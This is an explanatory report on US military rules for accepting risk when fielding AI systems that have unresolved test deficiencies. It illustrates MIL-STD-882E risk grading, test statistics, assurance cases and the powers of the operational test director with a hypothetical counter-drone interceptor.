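# Who may accept the risk of fielding military AI with known test deficiencies

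## What it means to accept risk when fielding military AI

Armed forces test new equipment before they issue it, and testing usually leaves something unresolved. A test deficiency may be a fault that the testers found or a question about performance or safety that they could not settle. The service can hold the equipment back until engineers have resolved the deficiency, or it can accept the risk, which means that an authorized official records a decision to proceed although a known risk remains. The choice becomes most pressing at fielding, when operational units receive a system for real use.

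In the United States, several people each accept part of the risk of fielding a military AI system. Acquisition officials accept the risk that it will injure people or damage equipment. An authorizing official accepts the cybersecurity risk of running its software on a military network. A milestone decision authority decides whether to produce it, and the commander who uses it in an operation accepts the risk of using it there. Each relies on different evidence. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the Air Force, states that leaders must determine at every stage of a system's life who may accept each risk and who may halt development or fielding if the risk is too great.

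The Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, and both names appear in current documents. For example, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) replaced a "DoD Instruction" on the same subject, but the main instructions on testing keep the older name.

### One interceptor, from the test range to a unit

Suppose the Army wants a counter-drone interceptor, a small guided aircraft that launches from a truck and rams hostile drones. A radar and a camera track objects in the air, and software classifies each one as a hostile drone, a friendly drone, a crewed aircraft or a bird. The officials and paperwork in this example are real, but the system and its figures are invented.

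A program manager runs the interceptor's development and purchase. A program executive officer ranks above the program manager and balances risk, cost, schedule and performance across several programs. The component acquisition executive, the Army's top acquisition official, ranks above both and may delegate program decisions downward. This description follows the 2022 text of *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), the Department of Defense's basic instruction on how it buys things. The department amended the instruction again in April 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

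In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, who hold the middle post. He described each new executive as "the single accountable official for portfolio outcomes" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Army has six of them, according to the U.S. Army's *The Army's 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities*. Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, these executives directly supervise engineers, contracting officers and testing staff. The people who check the interceptor against its specification may therefore work for the person responsible for delivering it on time.

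That check is developmental testing, and it comes first. Engineers fly target drones past the sensors, count right and wrong classifications, and report the results. The Department of Defense's guidebook for this stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), advises testers to look also for emergent behaviour and calibrated trust. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises from the parts working together. Trust is calibrated when operators rely on the system about as much as it deserves. The program manager then consults a representative of the users and decides which safety risks the program must eliminate or reduce and which it can accept. The resulting document is a safety risk acceptance, and the more serious the hazard, the more senior the person who signs it must be.

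In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the interceptor in conditions as close to combat as the range allows. An Army test agency outside the program office runs the tests. Officials first hold a readiness review to go through the open technical risks. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) also requires the program manager to give the testers any relevant safety risk acceptance before a test that may affect people's safety. Someone has therefore accepted a risk from the interceptor well before any unit owns one.

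The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or test director, oversees such tests from the Pentagon and reports on them to the Secretary and Congress. If the interceptor is on the director's oversight list, operational testing cannot start until the director has approved the plan, and the director writes an independent report afterwards. The Army agency's own report goes to the program manager and the Chief of Staff of the Army, the service chief responsible for organising, training and equipping the force.

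A modest interceptor program might not be on the list. The list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) cited in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programs left because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. Even so, the audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the director's remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

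After receiving the test reports, the milestone decision authority decides whether the interceptor enters its next phase, including production. An under secretary holds this role for some of the largest programs, but for the interceptor it would more likely be the component acquisition executive or the executive's delegate. An acquisition decision memorandum records the decision. A major program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the test director has sent a report to the Secretary and Congress.

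The classifier may not run on an Army network unless an authorizing official grants a separate permission, called an authority to operate. One grant may not be enough. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that approval for the Army's enterprise network does not carry over to equipment in the field, which needs its own assessment.

The Army then releases the interceptor to an air-defence battery, with training, manuals and a release document that may set limits. The battery deploys under a combatant commander, the senior officer who commands forces in a region or function and uses what the services supply. From then on, operational orders and rules of engagement determine where the battery may switch the interceptor on, what it may shoot at and who must approve a launch. If the interceptor is designed to fire without such approval, it may also have needed senior review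 years earlier under the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

### Buying, fielding and using

People often treat buying, fielding and using the interceptor as one decision. Buying it means spending money to make it. Fielding it means giving it to soldiers who will come to depend on it. Using it means switching it on where it can hit the wrong thing or miss the right one. The acquisition decision memorandum settles the purchase, but it gives a commander little reason to trust the classifier next to a civilian airport.

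The decisions do not always come in that order. One aim of the department's middle tier of acquisition, which is for rapid work, is to produce a prototype that units can keep and operate within five years of the program's start. That may be before anyone has decided on full production. For urgent needs, where the goal is fielding in less than two years, the Department of Defense instruction on operational testing provides for an assessment after deployment. A commander may then be using the interceptor while the testers still have open questions about it.

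Software complicates the order further. A program manager may combine pathways, using the conventional one for the launcher and airframe and the software pathway for the classifier. Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred one for software in March 2025. It requires new capabilities to reach users at least once a year, so the Army would field the classifier repeatedly, even though it would buy the launcher only once.

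When Hegseth announced the November reform, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The trade is real, but the two risks are connected, because a classification fault that the buyers let through becomes the battery's problem on the first night of use. Hegseth is betting that soldiers with no interceptor at all are in more danger. He is probably right about a base that drones attack every night, but probably wrong about a quiet one beside a busy air corridor. The official who signs for production cannot know which kind of base the battery will defend.

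### What testing can leave unresolved

The simplest kind of deficiency is a measured failure to meet a specification. Suppose testers fly 200 hostile drones, and the software flags 182 of them along with 26 objects that are not hostile. Its recall, the share of hostile drones that it catches, is 182/200, or 91 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "hostile" labels that are correct, is 182/208, or 87.5 per cent. If the specification demanded 95 per cent on both, the interceptor has failed by 4 points on recall and 7.5 on precision, and an official can weigh that shortfall. The official should also ask what the 26 false alarms were, because the percentage is the same whether they were gulls or helicopters.

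An untested condition has no such figure. It may never have snowed during the trial, for example, or the range's safety rules may have kept crewed aircraft away from the launcher. Testing a condition only a few times also leaves the error rate uncertain. If 30 friendly helicopters fly past and the software labels every one correctly, the true error rate could still be nearly one in ten, at 95 per cent confidence. Test agencies must write the limitations of a test into both the plan and the report, so the official accepting the risk can at least identify these gaps, but the official still has to guess how large the risk is.

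A sound test can also become out of date when the model changes. Suppose the contractor retrains the classifier after the operational test so that it recognises a new type of drone. The 91 per cent was measured on the old version. The new version may be better overall, or it may have become worse at telling birds from quadcopters, and no one can tell which from the old report.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires the program manager to write down in advance the criteria that will trigger new operational testing after fielding. The test organisations must help detect drift in the incoming data and support safeguards such as the ability to go back to an earlier version of the model. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by trial and reward, but the department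 intends to extend it once test procedures for those methods mature.

Of these deficiencies, a measured failure looks worst in a file, although it is the one officials understand best. This gives programs a bad incentive to test less, because they then have fewer failures to sign for, and the untested conditions take up only a few lines under "limitations".

### Why learned software makes this harder

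In older fire-control software, programmers wrote the decision rules, and an engineer could trace a bad decision back to one of them. A classifier's logic comes instead from patterns in the examples used to train it. The Department of Defense manual on AI testing describes such models as having "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the surrounding system and the operating conditions, and warns that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models. An engineer can read the interceptor's entire design and still not know that, for example, low sun behind a flock of geese will trigger a launch.

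So some conditions will always remain untested. The National Academies call it "a certainty" that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. The committee still endorsed the Air Force fielding AI in order to learn, after rigorous testing by a certified team, but advised leaning towards caution until testers and users have more experience. One speaker told the committee that an AI system may perform so well that leaders will have to decide whether to field it without fully trusting it.

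Good test results in one setting can be misleading about how a system will perform in another. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, built a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the agency put it in a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard, test pilots switched it off because of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers, as Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The simulation had not included a person who had to endure those manoeuvres. A soldier who sees the interceptor do something strange will also be able to switch it off.

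Frequent updates also leave less time for testing. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says in the same article that the services used to upgrade software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. AI updates, he says, may come "in hours and days". Delaying them is also risky, because the enemy adapts and the model becomes outdated. An official can freeze the interceptor's classifier and accept that it will miss new drones, or let it change and accept a version that has had little testing.

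Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that generative models have made it obsolete to test a system once and deploy it for good, and contrast these models with narrow systems that do one task and stay fixed. The contrast is too sharp, because even a classifier as narrow as the interceptor's can be out of date within a week if an opponent buys a different airframe. They are right, though, that the pressure is greatest on general-purpose models. A memorandum that Hegseth signed in January 2026 calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, while Courtney puts the usual wait for network approval at three to six months or longer. The same memorandum creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and Kane and Chaudhry note that this power extends to testing.

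Writing the model's version number into every risk acceptance would be a sensible precaution for the interceptor. Retraining the model would then suspend the acceptance until someone had looked at the new version's test results.

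## How a test deficiency becomes a graded risk with a named signatory

The interceptor's safety risk acceptance follows a fixed procedure set out in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012). Engineers describe a hazard, grade how severe and how likely the resulting accident would be, and look up the risk level in a table. They reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, and an official then accepts what remains. The risk level determines which official must sign, so people who disagree about an accident's probability are often also disagreeing about who that should be.

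This procedure covers only hazards, so some test deficiencies never enter it. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which means unintended death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. "The software labels a friendly helicopter hostile and the interceptor rams it" is a hazard. The same event in snow is also a hazard, even though nobody has tested the software in snow, because the definition includes potential conditions. The software's failure to catch 18 hostile drones in the earlier trial fits the definition poorly, since the interceptor did nothing and the enemy would do the damage. Engineers would normally record those misses as a performance shortfall and leave them to the operational testers.

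### Grading the hazard

The standard has four categories of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cause a loss of between $1 million and $10 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least one day of work or do $100,000 to $1 million of damage, and anything less severe is negligible.

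The top category, catastrophic, has no upper limit. It covers destroying an unmanned surveillance aircraft worth $12 million, ramming a crewed helicopter, and bringing down an airliner, so an official cannot tell from the grade alone whether one life is at stake or two hundred.

The standard rates probability on a separate scale and defines each level in words. A frequent accident is "likely to occur often in the life of an item", and an improbable one is so unlikely that the item's users can assume they may never see it. An appendix gives example figures for each probability level, which the table shows beside the resulting risk levels.

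| Probability level | Example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

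Another level, called eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard there. As long as a catastrophic hazard exists, its risk level cannot fall below medium. The remote band is so wide that a catastrophic hazard with a probability of 1 in 2,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 900,000 are both rated serious.

Programs may define the probability levels with other figures if they document them. In 2014 briefing slides, the Air Force allowed its programs to add figures only where these fit the standard's wording. Engineers should prefer measured rates, but if they have none they use the verbal definitions, which in practice means relying on their own judgement. For a new classifier, they will often have little else to rely on.

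### Reducing the risk and finding the signatory

The standard ranks the ways of reducing a risk by how well they work. The best is to eliminate the hazard through design. For example, the Army could buy a jammer, which cannot ram a helicopter. If that is not feasible, engineers can alter the design to make the accident less likely or less severe. They can also add a feature that interrupts it, such as a lock that blocks the launch when the target transmits a friendly identification code. An alarm on the operator's screen ranks below the lock. Procedures and training, such as having a trained soldier watch for the classifier's errors, come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards.

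The standard leaves the choice of signatories to the department's acquisition rules. The list is in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering:

- The component acquisition executive accepts high risks, or the Defense Acquisition Executive, who holds the equivalent post for the whole Pentagon.
- An official at the level of program executive officer accepts serious risks.
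- The program manager accepts medium and low risks.

The signatory must accept the risk before a test or fielding exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. Fielding decisions must address every serious and high risk. The program manager reports the other risks at technical reviews, but the instruction does not require anyone to raise them when the Army decides on fielding. A low enough grade therefore changes who signs and makes it less likely that anyone senior will hear about the hazard.

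Before an official accepts a serious or high risk, the users' representative must formally concur. The representative is the command designated to speak for the users when a system is fielded, or the command responsible for the exposed people and equipment when it is tested. The representative must be at the same level as the official who signs. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), a consultant's briefing on these rules, describes concurrence as a recommendation, because the official may still refuse a risk that the users were willing to take. On their plain wording, though, the rules do not let the official accept a risk that the users have refused. The air-defence units can therefore block acceptance of a high risk from the interceptor, but can only give their views on a medium one.

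Gill adds that an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration and given operating conditions. One hazard may therefore need several acceptances, for example before a developmental test, before an operational test and at fielding. At fielding, officials accept the current risk, not the lower risk the program hopes to reach later. If the identification lock is six months late, they accept the risk of fielding the interceptor without it. Acquisition officials keep the authority to accept risk even after units own the system.

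The standard has changed little since 2012. Two Pentagon engineering officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), describe a September 2023 amendment, Change 1, in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. The amendment added a definition of civilian harm and made programs identify requirements for limiting such harm, but none of the changes they list affects the risk table. A larger revision may follow. Their second briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A joint working group was considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a non-government standard. A revised version would be called 882F, but GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists Change 1 as the latest.

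The signing levels appear to have survived the introduction of portfolio acquisition executives, although the middle level has a new title. The Air Force gave that title to all its program executive officers on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's notice *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). Its process guidance treats the two titles as synonymous until the relevant policies change. The 2020 instruction refers to the "program executive officer-level", which is broad enough to cover the renamed officials. The official who signs for a serious risk is therefore also accountable for delivering the system.

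### The separate route for software

Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will fail from the records of other bearings. Software has no such record, because each program is usually written for one application. The Department of Defense standard calls the probability that a software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers therefore also have to ask how much control the software has over something dangerous, and they sort each function into one of five control categories:

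- **Autonomous:** the software controls hazardous equipment, and no one can detect a fault and intervene in time to prevent an accident.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software has the same control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
- **Redundant fault tolerant:** a person or another system must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition.
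- **Influential:** the software supplies safety-related information for decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety.

The control category and the severity of the accident together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5. The index is not a measure of risk. It determines the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing that the program must carry out. For a catastrophic accident the rules work out like this:

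| Control category | Criticality index | Required work | Risk level if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | The same | High |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| Influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
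| No safety impact | 5 | None | None |

An index of 4 arises only for less severe accidents. It requires some safety testing, and the risk is low if the program omits that testing.

When required work is missing, the program manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal risk assessment at the level in the table, and must record the choice. For example, if the interceptor fires by itself within two seconds of detecting a target, its targeting function is autonomous and has an index of 1. If the program skips the code analysis, the risk is rated high by default, even if the interceptor performed perfectly in range tests, and the component acquisition executive must sign to accept it.

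Giving a soldier ten seconds to cancel the launch makes the function semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1. If a soldier must approve every launch, the program can argue that the function is redundant fault tolerant. That lowers the index to 2 and the default risk to serious, which a less senior official may accept. The argument depends on independent safeguards, so the soldier needs a way to identify the object without the classifier, such as a clear view of the aircraft or a feed from air traffic control. A soldier who sees only a red box marked "hostile" will approve the classifier's mistakes, so an approval button alone should not change the category.

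A program may still find a defect after completing all the work. A non-binding appendix offers example criteria for grading the defect by how many independent safeguards stand between it and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with no safeguards, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. Suppose tests show that the software mistakes a helicopter seen head-on for a large drone. The risk is high if the interceptor fires by itself, serious if the identification lock is added, and medium if a soldier who can see the helicopter is added as well. These criteria give programs a good reason to build safeguards, but also a reason to overstate how many they have.

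The required code analysis is poorly suited to learned software, because the classifier's behaviour comes from its training, not from rules an analyst can read in the code. A program could complete the analysis and avoid the default rating of high through paperwork alone. An assessor who followed the appendix's advice to treat insufficient evidence as a risk would not accept the code analysis as enough.

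### What sixty clean passes prove

Suppose testers present the interceptor with 60 crewed friendly aircraft and the software misclassifies none of them. As with the 30 helicopters earlier, the true error rate could still be well above zero. If the software misclassifies a proportion *p* of friendly aircraft, the chance of 60 correct results is (1 − *p*)^60. This equals 5 per cent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent. Any higher error rate would produce 60 correct results less than one time in 20, so the testers can exclude it with 95 per cent confidence, but they cannot exclude a rate of 4 per cent. After *n* trials without an error, the upper bound at this confidence level is approximately 3/*n*.

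We can turn this into a risk level by expressing the probability per encounter and assuming for now that the interceptor rams every aircraft the software misclassifies.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Probability level | Risk level | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | Probable | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 299 | Just under 1 in 100 | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |
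| 2,995 | Just under 1 in 1,000 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer level |
| About 3 million | Just under 1 in 1,000,000 | Improbable | Medium | Program manager |

Going from 60 trials to 299 requires five times as much flying and does not change who signs. Going to about 3,000 would change the signatory, but only if the software makes no errors. A single error in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 0.16 per cent, which makes the risk high again. The testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further errors, to get back below 1 in 1,000.

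The standard's rules for grading probability do not set a confidence level. An official could therefore take "zero errors in 60" to mean an error rate of zero, call the accident improbable and let the program manager sign. That would misread the evidence. Even at 50 per cent confidence, a low requirement, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.1 per cent, and the risk is still high.

Counting per encounter also gives the program a lower risk rating. The verbal definitions refer to the life of an item, although the appendix lets programs use other units, such as missile firings or flight hours. Suppose one launcher, with its radar and software, meets 1,000 friendly aircraft over its service life. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000 per encounter, the chance of at least one misclassification is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent, which is far inside the frequent band. The same 3,000 clean trials therefore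 support a rating of serious per encounter but high per launcher.

If a launcher meets 1,000 aircraft in its life, keeping the chance of an error over that life below 1 in 1,000 requires an error rate below about 1 in a million per encounter. Showing that takes about 3 million trials without an error. At one pass every five minutes, day and night, those trials would take more than 28 years, whereas the 3,000 passes needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 per encounter would take 250 hours. Applying the same limit to a fleet would require even more trials, and a single launcher beside a busy air corridor might meet 1,000 aircraft in a few weeks. The program has to document whether its probability is per encounter, per launcher lifetime or for the fleet, and an official asked to sign for a serious risk should check that first.

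Adding a safeguard can lower the figure with far fewer trials than testing alone. Suppose the identification lock stops at least 99 of every 100 mistaken launches. The upper bound of 4.9 per cent from the 60 passes then falls to about 0.05 per cent per encounter, and the risk drops to the "serious" level. Showing that the lock works this well takes another 299 trials without a failure. The program then needs 359 trials in total instead of 2,995, but confidence in the result is somewhat lower because both bounds have to hold at once.

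But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the lock and the classifier fail independently. A helicopter returning with a dead transponder and trailing smoke sends no friendly code and looks unlike anything in the training data.

### Where the arithmetic fails for learned software

All these figures are based on the assumptions that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the software stays the same. Machine learning makes each of these assumptions harder to meet.

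The 60 passes may not be independent. They might come from six helicopters that each flew past ten times. If the software treats a given helicopter the same way on every pass, the testers have run only six trials, and the upper bound is 39 per cent. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that most models are deterministic once trained, and that the variation comes from the data they receive. A thousand replays of one recording therefore count as one trial. Errors are also shared across a fleet. A worn part fails in one launcher, but a hundred launchers with the same model will make the same mistake whenever the same light falls on the same type of helicopter.

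Unrepresentative trials do more damage, because adding more of them does not help. Suppose testers flew all 3,000 passes in clear weather, but a tenth of the aircraft near the base arrive in snow. If the error rate in snow is 5 per cent, the overall rate is at least 0.5 per cent, five times the limit that the trial seemed to establish. Another 30,000 passes in clear weather would not reveal this. The National Academies committee found that theory does not yet explain well how models behave when noise or faulty sensors corrupt their data, and that models often fail in brittle and unintuitive ways. Engineers therefore cannot simply infer how a model will perform in snow from its results in clear weather.

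The Department of Defense manual on testing AI requires an independent test dataset. The dataset must share no examples with the data used in development, the developers may not see it, and it must include conditions unlike those in training. This stops developers from tuning the classifier to the test data. However, the dataset may contain synthetic examples, which would probably make up much of a 3,000-trial campaign. The testers would then have measured how the classifier handles simulated snow, and someone would still have to show that simulated snow is close enough to real snow.

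Error rates from trials do not predict error rates against an intelligent opponent, because those rates are averages over encounters that were not chosen to cause errors. If an enemy discovers that a drone flying just below a helicopter makes the software label both as hostile, the enemy can send one every night, and an error that was rare on the range becomes routine. Testers can look for such tricks, and the manual calls for them to evaluate models under adversarial attack, but if they find none, they still cannot estimate the probability of such an error. The safest course is to grade any error that an enemy could trigger at will as frequent.

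Updates are the most predictable of these problems. A retrained classifier is a new configuration, so on Gill's account the old acceptance does not cover it. If the contractor retrained the model every month and the Army wanted 3,000 clean passes each time, the Army would need 36,000 a year. Regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check whether anything has got worse, takes less effort, and the National Academies committee considers it necessary after retraining. It will show whether the classifier has lost the ability to recognise helicopters from the old tests, but not how the new version handles situations those tests never included. Testers must also consider that a model may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the launcher's computer, even without retraining.

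The risk table is still useful for learned software. With 60 clean passes, "high" is the right answer under almost any assumption, and a senior official should sign. The problem arises when a program claims "remote" and the form has no place to record the assumptions behind that claim.

### Assurance cases

One way to put those assumptions on paper is an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people from the Pentagon's AI office, proposes building one for every military AI system. The main claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The program plans how to support this claim, assembles the argument and evidence, and maintains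 both while units use the system.

For the interceptor, the claim about friendly aircraft might rest on four smaller ones:

- The classifier's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in the tested conditions. The evidence is 3,000 clean trials.
- The tested conditions match those at the bases where the Army will use it. The evidence is a comparison of weather and air traffic records with the test log.
- The identification lock works when the classifier fails. The evidence is a set of trials in which testers deliberately feed the lock false targets.
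- Nobody will install a retrained model without new tests. The evidence is a procedure and the name of the person who enforces it.

The risk table has room only for the error rate, but a reviewer who reads the whole case can see whether the comparison of conditions is missing or leaves out winter.

Kapusta and colleagues also want to bring together specialists who now work separately. In their example, security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability, and neither group notices that manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. A single argument covering both security and safety gives someone a reason to ask about that danger. The researchers expect the method to speed up fielding too, because developers would know from the start what evidence they need.

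The proposal has weaknesses. It defines a system as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. But it sets no threshold for "sufficient", and people can become confident because an argument is long and well written. The developer also chooses the risk assessment methods. A team that has to deliver an interceptor will naturally collect evidence that it works, so the Army would need to pay someone else to look for flaws in the argument.

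The phrase "within its defined scope" also lets a program make its claim true by narrowing the scope, for example to clear weather with no crewed aircraft within five kilometres. That limit is honest if the battery can keep to it. A battery at a base beside an airport cannot, so the claim, though true, is worthless to the people who have to use the interceptor there.

An assurance case also adds no trials. If it rests on 60 trials without an error, the true error rate may still be almost 5 per cent, however many simulations and expert opinions the program adds. Keeping the case up to date would be laborious, since part of it must be revisited after every retraining, and a hurried team will be tempted to copy last month's text. Kapusta and colleagues leave templates, worked examples and a database of common AI hazards to future work.

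Their definition of an assured system also does not assign a signatory. Under the 2020 instruction, someone still has to grade the risk as high, serious, medium or low and ask the official responsible for that level to accept it. The most practical use of an assurance case for the interceptor would be to attach it to that request, so that the component acquisition executive can read what the testers flew, in what weather, and against which version of the model.

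## What operational testers can and cannot stop

Most of the officials who accept the interceptor's risks are also responsible for delivering it. Congress created the test director in 1983 to give itself and the Secretary of Defense a judgement from someone without that responsibility. It acted after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed in tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The director can keep an operational test from starting and delay full-rate production until a report is ready, but cannot stop the Army from buying a weapon in small numbers or a commander from using it.

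### The director's powers

Section 139 of title 10, the federal law on the armed forces, protects the director's independence. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The director may take views directly to the Secretary without any other official's approval, send observers to operational tests, and see any department record the work requires. The director may also designate a smaller program as a major one for these purposes, according to the current text in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, and so could bring a modest program like the interceptor under the rules for large ones.

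Section 4171 of title 10 of the U.S. Code contains most of those rules. The director's written approval of a major program's test plan also covers the funding, and the director decides how many units the service must buy for the test. After the test, the director reports an opinion on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if ordinary users can do their mission with it, and suitable if they can keep it working in the field. Full-rate production cannot begin until the Secretary and the congressional defense committees have the report.

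The section does not require the opinion to be favourable. The milestone decision authority could approve full-rate production the day after the director reports that the interceptor is neither effective nor suitable. However, the congressional committees must receive the same report as the Secretary, who may attach comments but may not edit it. Congress funds production, so a bad report can still lead it to cut the program's funding in the next budget.

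For learned software, the opinion on whether the test was adequate may be more useful than the opinion on how the system performed. After sixty clean passes, a director could truthfully report that the interceptor performed well but that the test was too small to show whether it is safe near helicopters.

The section also limits what counts as a test. An assessment based only on modelling, simulation or program documents cannot meet the requirement for an operational test before full-rate production. Replaying recorded video through the classifier is a useful engineering check, but soldiers must still test the interceptor in the field. The contractor's employees may help conduct a major program's test only in jobs they would also do in combat.

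Section 4172 covers live-fire testing. Testers fire realistic munitions at vehicles and other systems that protect their users, and fire missiles and major munitions at realistic targets. The Secretary may waive these tests by certifying to Congress, normally early in development, that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The certification must come with a plan for evaluating the system another way. The U.S. Code also lets the President suspend the whole section in wartime. Section 4171 has no matching waiver for operational tests.

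The director therefore has the most leverage over the test plan. Program managers who need an approved plan to reach full-rate production have good reason to negotiate over its terms, such as snow, night flying and the number of helicopters. But a director who withheld approval for long would probably lose, because the Secretary outranks the director and the President can appoint someone else.

### Weapons already at war

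These rules restrict production but do little to keep the military from using what has already been built. The Army can give a battery interceptors from the small early batches, which work as well as later ones, before the director finishes writing the report.

The best-known case is the Predator, a remotely piloted surveillance drone whose problems had nothing to do with AI. It had already flown over Bosnia and Kosovo when the Air Force put it through its initial operational test in October 2000. A year later the test director, Thomas Christie, reported that the Predator as tested was not operationally effective or suitable. It located targets inaccurately, its communications were poor, fairly mild weather interfered with its missions, and it was unreliable. That month, Predators armed with Hellfire missiles were flying combat missions over Afghanistan.

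The Air Force kept buying Predators for years after the report and did not retire the last of them until 2018. The report gave Congress a written account of the drone's faults from someone outside the program, but it is hard to say what else it changed. Later Predators had better sensors, and some had wings that could shed ice, but the demands of the war could explain those improvements on their own.

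Christie was probably right about the aircraft that the testers flew. It was an unarmed Predator, and they measured it against its planned missions, which differed from its mission in the war. Inaccurate target location is a serious fault in a drone that has to pass coordinates to another aircraft, but it is less serious in one that marks the target with its own laser and fires its own missile. Commanders also had few other ways to watch one place for most of a day on live video.

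The interceptor's defenders should be careful about citing the Predator as a precedent, because Predator crews could see the faults for themselves. They could tell when the picture had frozen, and after a winter they knew what ice did to the wings. A classifier that mistakes one helicopter in a thousand for a drone gives its users no such warning. A battery could be satisfied with the interceptor after months of use, but that would be almost no evidence about how often the classifier makes this error.

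Section 4171 did not require a report on early use when the Predator went to war, but Congress added that requirement in 2006. If the department decides to put a major program into operational use, or releases procurement money for it, before the full-rate decision, the director must send the Secretary and the committees the report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The same act let the director add information about a system's capabilities to the two opinions. A director could now write that a drone fails at supporting air strikes in bad weather but works well for watching a road in daylight, which would help a commander more than a finding of "not effective".

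The 2006 rule's weakness is its timing. The report comes after the decision it is about, and it draws on operational testing that may have barely begun. The live-fire law has handled this better since 2008, because it explicitly requires a report on the status of the testing, which can be written at any time. A one-page list of what nobody has tested yet would be more useful to the battery in its first month than a complete evaluation a year later.

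### Programs outside the director's reach

A program that the director does not oversee still undergoes testing. Under the Defense Acquisition University's guidance, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the service itself approves the test documents. The Army's test agency would run its flight trials and report to the Chief of Staff as usual, but nobody outside the Army would have to agree that the trials were good enough. The Pentagon's drone portfolio manager also has some control over drone testing.

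Military Times reports that in February 2026 the director oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The director's action officers, who each follow a set of programs, told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain testing requirements. GAO reports this concern but does not present it as proven.

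Secret programs are harder to judge because the list of overseen programs is restricted and omits the most highly classified ones. The Pentagon tells the services about those directly, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs.

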